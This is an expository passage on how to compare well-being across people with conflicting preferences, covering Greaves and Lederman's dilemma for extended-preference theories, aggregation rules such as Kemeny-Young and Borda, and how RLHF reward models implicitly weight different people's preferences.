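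1. A group that can win one dispute against everyone else is decisive. Suppose a is better than b whenever the group's members prefer a and everyone else prefers b. Let the members rank a above b and b above c, and let everyone else rank b above both a and c. Then a is better than b by supposition, b is better than c by weak Pareto, and a is better than c by transitivity. We have not said how the outsiders rank a against c. By independence, therefore, a is better than c whenever the members prefer it. Similar steps cover every other pair.
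2. There is a smallest decisive group, and each of its members has a veto. The whole population is decisive, by weak Pareto. If two groups are decisive, an argument like the one in step 1 shows that the people who belong to both are also decisive, so one smallest group lies inside all the others. If the rule ever ranked a pair against a member's strict preference, everyone else would be decisive without her, and she could not belong to the smallest group.
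3. The smallest group is the whole population. If it left someone out, then by anonymity we could swap her with a member and get another smallest group, but there is only one.

Most of this comes from earlier work. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved the result about the smallest group. Weymark assumed that "at least as good as" is transitive, not just "better than", so a pair goes unranked whenever two members have opposite strict preferences about it. If only "better than" is transitive, a rule could instead rank all such pairs as equally good. That would hardly help, since one person with eccentric preferences could then make Queen Victoria and a Roman slave count as equally well off.

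Without the weak principle, the theorist also has no argument for Acceptance, so the large set may include two situations of the same person. Laurence would then have a veto over whether Makena is better off eating meat, which contradicts Ordinary Preference Satisfaction.

Adler (2016) independently reached a parallel result in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, which examines theories on which ideal advisers' preferences determine what is morally better. If the advisers could have any consistent rankings at all, similar conditions leave only the Strong Pareto Rule.

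### Giving up independence

Greaves and Lederman recommend that the theorist respond to the theorem by rejecting independence, for which they know of no good argument in this setting. In voting theory, one argument for independence is that it discourages voters from misreporting their preferences, but that argument doesn't apply here because no one is voting. The theorist could instead reject sufficient diversity on the grounds that her rule has to handle only the preferences people actually have. But her theory should also imply how well off people would be if their preferences were different, and the theorem applies again to a rule that covers all those cases. She could also reject transitivity and require only that betterness have no cycles, but Greaves and Lederman think most people would give up the preference-satisfaction theory before accepting such a strange relation.

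Adler finds independence more plausible, at least for moral betterness. If a government is choosing between a policy that promotes happiness and one that promotes liberty, it would be odd if which is better depended on whether a health policy was also under consideration. But independence rules out letting people's rankings of other lives affect how two lives compare, whereas this example is about which options are available, and the list of extended alternatives never changes. Adler concedes that the amount of incomparability the Strong Pareto Rule generates could be a reason to give up independence.

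The most promising model that Greaves and Lederman mention is the Kemeny-Young rule. It measures the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and it selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's. Suppose 100 people rank three alternatives as follows:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25 | a, b, c |
| 40 | b, c, a |
| 35 | c, a, b |

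Majority voting produces a cycle here, because 60 people prefer a to b, 65 prefer b to c, and 75 prefer c to a. The Kemeny-Young ranking is b, c, a. It has 120 disagreements with people's rankings (35 about b and c, 25 about c and a, and 60 about b and a), and every other ranking has at least 130. The rule violates independence because it would put a first if everyone moved c to the bottom without changing their minds about a and b. Nobody has a veto, because the citizen who thinks education is harmful adds only one disagreement to the total.

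Greaves and Lederman do not recommend this rule as it stands. It works only for finite lists, ignores preferences among lotteries, and produces only a ranking, though the theorist also needs unit comparisons. They suggest looking for a version that takes everyone's utilities as input and produces a utility scale, but they do not have one.

Even a perfect version would solve only the problem of combining rankings. The Kemeny-Young rule respects unanimous strict preferences, but when applied to the preferences that produced the cycle, it has to rank at least one person's situations against her own preference. That violates Acceptance, and without Acceptance the theorist again faces the first horn of the dilemma.

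### Requiring agreement

The remaining option is to make rational people agree. The strong preferences-betterness principle turns the weak principle's "if" into "if and only if":

a ⪰ᵢ b if and only if a ⪰ b.

Strict preferences between incomparable lives are now irrational. If everyone's idealised preferences match the same ordering, they match one another, so the Principle of Full Coincidence follows. The theorist then needs no aggregation rule. At least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational, and both are if neither life is better than the other.

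On this third horn, the theory is consistent and may deliver plenty of comparisons, but Greaves and Lederman identify three problems. The most general is that a person's idealised preferences no longer depend on her alone. In the original theory, we could correct each person's preferences separately and then derive the facts about well-being. Now Robert counts as fully informed and rational only if he agrees with an idealised Sarah. If Sarah had never existed, his idealised preferences might have been different, even though he has no particular concern for her.

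Idealisation may also replace people's fundamental values, since information and consistency alone would not bring Olga and Neil to agree. Some theorists give weight to informed preferences because they express what the person most deeply cares about, and those theorists should reject the strong principle. Both problems also apply to a theory that keeps the weak principle but somehow removes most disagreement.

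The last problem is that the theory is circular, though it is supposed to explain what well-being is. On this theory, one life is better than another because people like Zeyad would rationally prefer it, and Zeyad's preference is rational because it agrees with what is better. Greaves and Lederman compare this with the proposal that 1 + 1 equals 2 because a rational agent believes so, where being rational includes having true beliefs about mathematics.

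We can test how serious this is by asking whether the principles select any particular ordering. In the restaurant, both people get the dinner they want in w₂, and neither does in w₃. Consider two rankings that everyone might share:

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | (w₂, Makena) | (w₂, Laurence) |
| Second | (w₃, Makena) | (w₃, Laurence) |
| Third | (w₂, Laurence) | (w₂, Makena) |
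| Worst | (w₃, Laurence) | (w₃, Makena) |

Ordinary Preference Satisfaction, Strict Unanimity and the strong principle all hold if everyone's idealised preferences and the well-being ordering follow ranking A. They also hold if both follow ranking B. Yet Makena is better off than Laurence under ranking A and worse off under ranking B, whatever the two of them eat. The principles require preferences and well-being to match, and any shared ranking can meet that requirement.

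Greaves and Lederman add that, on a standard account of what would be true if things were different, people's idealised preferences are the ones they have in the closest possible world where everyone is rational and informed and agrees. The theory therefore starts from people's actual psychology, which could favour one ranking over another, so it is not empty.

But we need to know what makes a world of agreement close, for example whether converting Olga completely is a smaller change than adjusting a million people slightly. An answer would serve as an aggregation rule. If we count the pairs of alternatives on which people would have to reverse their preferences, the closest agreement is the Kemeny-Young ranking. For the preferences that gave Olga and Neil the cycle, six rankings tie, each requiring four reversals. None of the six ranks both of them as better off in the careers they prefer,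 and four rank both as worse off in those careers. Ordinary Preference Satisfaction still holds, but only because the idealised Olga and Neil no longer want what the actual ones want. A different measure of closeness might break the tie, but no shared ranking could keep all four of the preferences that produced the cycle.

### Could a defender accept the costs?

A defender could argue that agreement is part of what rationality means. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that fully rational people have the same desires by definition, because justifying a desire means giving reasons that other people could also recognise as justifying it. If he is right, it is no surprise that Robert's idealised preferences depend on Sarah's.

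Adler replies that people can justify opposite preferences in the same way. One person prefers Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she has had since childhood, another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason, and they can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Smith would have to exclude justifications that refer to the person's own values, which the ordinary idea of rationality does not clearly do. Adler concedes that it is still reasonable to believe rationality has this hidden requirement, much as people used the word "water" before they knew about H₂O. But this concession is about impartial moral preferences, and it is harder to believe that there is only one rational preference between being an academic and being a banker.

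A theorist who already lets idealisation change people's fundamental values would find the second drawback easier to accept, but she would still have to explain why better reasoning should lead everyone to the same values. If she says that some lives are worth more, she has adopted an objective-list theory. If she says only that idealised people must agree by definition, she needs a measure of closeness to determine what they agree on, and she has to defend that measure without appealing to what is good for people.

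The extended-preference theorist could avoid the circularity by claiming only that rational preferences and well-being always coincide, not that preferences explain well-being. Greaves and Lederman allow that some version of the third horn may be the best she can do. But she would then need another explanation of why one person is better off than another, and she turned to extended preferences because she didn't have one.

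## Other grounds for comparison, and AI trained on many people's preferences

Greaves and Lederman recommend that preference-satisfaction theorists stop basing comparisons between people on extended preferences and try either structuralism or primitivism. Structuralists compare people by the structure of each person's own ranking of situations. Primitivists hold that one person's desire can simply be stronger than another's, regardless of their rankings.

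### Comparing people by the shape of their rankings

If the list of situations is finite, a structuralist can number each person's situations upward from 1, the least preferred. Emily prefers x to y and y to z, so her numbers are 3 for x, 2 for y and 1 for z. Faruk has the opposite ranking, so his are 1, 2 and 3. On the simplest structuralist proposal, two people are equally well off when their situations have the same number. Emily and Faruk are then equally well off in y, Emily is better off than Faruk in x, and Faruk is better off in z. Differences between the numbers provide unit comparisons, so a move from y to x benefits Emily as much as it harms Faruk.

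These numbers can conflict with a person's preferences among lotteries. The person who was indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana gains as much in rank from exchanging a coconut for a strawberry as from exchanging a strawberry for a banana, but the first exchange is worth more than twice as much on her utility scale. The zero-one rule avoids this conflict by giving each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, and using their preferences among lotteries to set the utilities in between. If a change is worth 0.3 to Emily and 0.5 to Faruk on these scales, the rule implies that it matters more to Faruk.

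Greaves and Lederman list three objections to the zero-one rule and its relatives. One is that the rule implies that everyone has the same amount at stake between their worst and best options. If the only options are flavours of ice cream, the choice would matter as much to John, who hardly cares, as to Kate, who cares a great deal. A structuralist can reply that the scale should run from the worst to the best of all conceivable options. Greaves and Lederman concede that it is then less obvious that people differ in how much they have at stake.

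The rule is also arbitrary, as Sen objected. Instead of equalising the range of everyone's utilities, we could equalise their mean and variance. Suppose there are ten options. Emily loves one and is indifferent among the other nine, while Faruk likes five equally and dislikes the other five equally. Under the zero-one rule, going from worst to best is worth the same to both of them. If we equalise variances, it is worth two-thirds more to Emily than to Faruk. Greaves and Lederman mention an argument for the variance rule by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, but those three were not discussing how to compare people's well-being.

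Finally, the comparisons depend on which options are included. When the restaurant serves only meat and fish, Laurence's scale runs from 0 for meat to 1 for fish. Suppose the kitchen adds lobster, which Laurence likes far more than either and Makena ranks between them. Lobster is now at 1 on his scale, and fish might drop to 0.4. His preference for fish over meat now counts for less against Makena's preference for meat, though neither has changed their mind about the two dishes. Including every possible option would prevent this, but Greaves and Lederman doubt that "every possible option" has a clear enough meaning.

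The Borda rule is also based on rank position, and is the best-known way to combine rankings without the independence condition of the Spinelessness Theorem. It adds up the numbers each alternative gets from people's rankings. For the 100 people whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the Borda scores are 210 for c, 205 for b and 185 for a. The rule therefore puts c first, although most of these people prefer b to c and the Kemeny-Young rule puts b first.

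An extended-preference theorist could apply the Borda rule to people's rankings of extended alternatives, but Greaves and Lederman see little point in it. Someone who thinks an alternative's position in a ranking is informative enough for this could compare people by their ordinary rankings, without extended preferences.

### Strength of desire and common units

We often say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. Primitivists take such remarks at face value. They hold that there are basic facts about how strongly each person desires a situation, which provide level comparisons, and about how much each person prefers one situation to another, which provide unit comparisons. Greaves and Lederman worry that the remark about the children may mean only that one child prefers having the scoop to going without it by a larger margin than the other does. If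 all such remarks work this way, they support unit comparisons but not level comparisons.

Primitivism avoids the objections to structuralism, because it allows Kate to have more at stake than John and does not depend on a list of options. But it does not explain what makes Kate's desire stronger than John's. Knowing what Kate would give up for her favourite flavour would only tell us how strong that desire is compared with her other desires. Greaves and Lederman say the foundations need much more work, and they give primitivism about as good a chance as structuralism.

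Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit outside anyone's preferences. They expressly set extended preferences aside and use only people's rankings of outcomes. Suppose that each person's utility rises by exactly t whenever they get t more kilos of rice, whatever else they have. A utility difference of 5 then means the same thing for everyone, namely the value of five more kilos of rice. Caradonna and Raines replace rice with any family of changes φₜ to the state of society that add up as amounts of rice do, so that making the change for 2 and then the change for 3 is the same as making the change for 5. People's utilities are comparable if a single family satisfies this equation for every person i, every state x and every feasible amount t:

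uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

The equation still holds if we add a constant to one person's utilities, so a common unit allows unit comparisons but not level comparisons. Setting the unit this way also requires some change that everyone would welcome, and no such change exists for two people with exactly opposite preferences.

Often several units qualify, and they can lead to different social rankings. In large and varied enough groups with preferences over lotteries, a planner could add up ordinary von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, utilities scaled from 0 to 1, or logarithms of utilities, and each method has its own common unit. Caradonna and Raines say that the choice among these methods must rest on further economic or ethical considerations, so the problem of arbitrariness remains.

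They claim only that a planner who uses their unit is being consistent, not that the unit measures how well off people feel. A preference-satisfaction theorist needs more than consistency. A kilo of rice may do much more for a hungry person than for a well-fed one, and using a scale that counts it equally for both repeats the mistake of the economists who treated an extra dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor.

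### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, face a similar problem when a system affects people who disagree. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the usual theoretical argument for combining everyone's preferences appeals to a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the AI system's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. It also assumes that the system prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

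U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose a system has to choose between options A and B, and we give Emily and Faruk equal weight:

| | Emily's utility | Faruk's utility | Sum | Sum with Faruk's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The sum is higher for A. If we double Faruk's numbers, the sum is higher for B, although the new numbers represent the same preferences. Doubling his weight would have the same effect. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until we put Emily and Faruk on a common scale. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, make the same point about economic policy. They add that an economist who observes only people's choices has no information about the right scale.

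Harsanyi's own argument for equal weights relies on his impartial observer, who needs extended preferences to put people's utilities on one scale, and these preferences may differ between observers. Greaves and Lederman apply Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to differing extended preferences. If people's extended preferences and the well-being ordering all obey the axioms, and the ordering respects unanimous preferences, it must be a weighted sum of people's extended utilities. They see nothing implausible in this result, which only narrows the form of the aggregation rule. The theorist would still have to decide how much weight Olga's extended utilities get relative to Neil's.

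### Consistency of choice as a unit

The standard way to train AI systems on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses from an AI system and say which they prefer. Developers pool these choices and typically use them to fit a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then train the AI system to produce responses with high scores.

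To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. They usually assume that the probability of choosing response y over response y′ is the logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(y) − u(y′)))

If the two utilities are equal, a person chooses each response half the time. She chooses y 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Doubling her utilities now changes the model's predictions, making her choices more consistent. The model therefore seems to provide the common unit that Harsanyi's theorem lacks, since a difference of 1 is whatever makes someone choose one response over another 73% of the time.

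However, consistency can depend on things other than how much is at stake. Suppose Petra mildly dislikes long summaries but is sure of this preference, and picks the shorter of two summaries 95% of the time. Quinn is comparing two answers about his medical treatment. He finds them hard to judge and picks the better one only 62% of the time. The model assigns Petra a utility difference of about 3 and Quinn a difference of about 0.5, although Quinn has much more at stake.

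A more general version of the model multiplies the utility difference by a number β, which represents how reliably a person chooses what she prefers. If we double β and halve all her utilities, the predictions stay the same. We therefore cannot tell from Petra's choices whether she cares a lot or just chooses reliably. If we give everyone the same β, we assume that people differ only in how much they care. The method resembles structuralism, except that it equalises the randomness in people's choices instead of the range of their utilities. It allows Kate to care more than John about ice cream, but the choice of what to equalise still looks arbitrary. This is an inference from Greaves and Lederman's objections, since they do not discuss AI.

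Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the logistic model to estimate each participant's utilities separately from choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They work out which system would maximise a weighted sum of utilities, and cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using such a sum. They take the weights as given and do not argue that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. They do not cite Greaves and Lederman. They point out that whoever sets the weights has power over the outcome, but leave open who that should be.

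The scale of a person's utilities can depend greatly on how consistently they answer. In the kidney study, participants who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. Someone who answered carelessly would change more often, and the model would assign them smaller utilities. If a set of utilities predicts all of someone's answers correctly, making those utilities larger always improves the fit, so the standard statistical penalty that Wojtowicz and colleagues add on large values determines how large they are.

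Some of Wojtowicz and colleagues' results do not need comparisons between people. Among 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses, maximising the sum of utilities left some worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person rules this out, but lowers the average somewhat. Whether someone is worse off than under random choice depends only on their own utilities, and doubling those utilities would not change the answer, whereas the average depends on how everyone's utilities are scaled.

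### Pooling everyone's answers

Developers usually pool people's answers without estimating individual utilities, so the result can differ from the sum of utilities even if the logistic scale is accurate. Suppose nine people prefer response A to response B by 0.5 each on that scale, and a tenth prefers B by 6. B has the higher total utility, because 6 exceeds the nine people's combined 4.5. But each of the nine chooses A 62% of the time, and the tenth almost never does, so A wins about 56% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score. A stronger preference for B would barely change this, because the tenth person already chooses B almost every time.

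With more than two responses, pooling works like the Borda rule, which scores each response by adding up how many others each person ranks below it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If every response is compared with every other equally often, the share of comparisons that a response wins reflects its Borda score. Developers who pool answers therefore rely largely on rank position, even if they describe their goal as maximising utility.

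Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much welfare such methods can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any system could achieve and the average utility that the method achieves. The best possible guarantee is a distortion of about β/2, where β is again the reliability of people's choices. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. It searches for a system whose responses no other system's responses would beat in a majority of comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse, and exponentially worse when the trained system must stay close to the model it started from.

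The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because highly reliable choices reveal little about strength of preference. A utility difference of 5 makes someone choose the better response more than 99% of the time, so a difference of 10 produces almost the same choices. The definition of distortion assumes that we can average different people's utilities. The results show how far a method can fall short of the highest average without establishing that this average measures welfare.

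One could instead defend pooling as a way to avoid comparing utilities. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose combining people's choices rather than their utilities. In their example, 90% of one group and 30% of an equally large group prefer a to b. The sum of utilities favours a if everyone's preference is equally strong, but b if preferences in the second group are three times as strong. Their rule, with equal weight on each group, chooses a 60% of the time in both cases.

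Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled feedback has much the same effect in their model if the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. On average, each person fares as well as if the system answered every question by randomly picking one of the people who had judged it and following that person's choice. Developers therefore set each person's weight when they decide whom to ask and how often.

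### Weights that do not measure welfare

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the preferences collected in training are about welfare. Developers often ask people which response is more helpful or less harmful, so people judge the response rather than what would be good for themselves. Even when the question is about personal benefit, the answers may leave out something important. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Counting their answers equally might be a reasonable way to promote their immediate welfare, but it would ignore the copyright holders' claims.

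A preference-satisfaction theorist has a related reason for caution, since quick comparisons of chatbot responses need not reflect anyone's idealised preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other ways to combine people's answers. A developer could give copyright holders a veto, or give more weight to the people most affected by harmful content, who may also know most about its effects. They distinguish a procedure for making decisions from a standard for what makes a decision right, and they treat people's stated preferences as evidence about what matters. They themselves propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

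Greaves and Lederman's argument concerns what makes it true that one person is better off than another, so it is not an objection to any of these procedures. A developer who gives everyone equal weight because equal influence is fair, or who lets participants vote or bargain over the weights, makes no claim about that. The argument applies to a developer who says that a system maximises total welfare and that people's preferences alone determine how much welfare each of them has. She needs a reason to think that her scale measures well-being, and neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the logistic model provides one. If she set the weights by people's health or income instead, she would be relying on a different theory of what makes a life go well.
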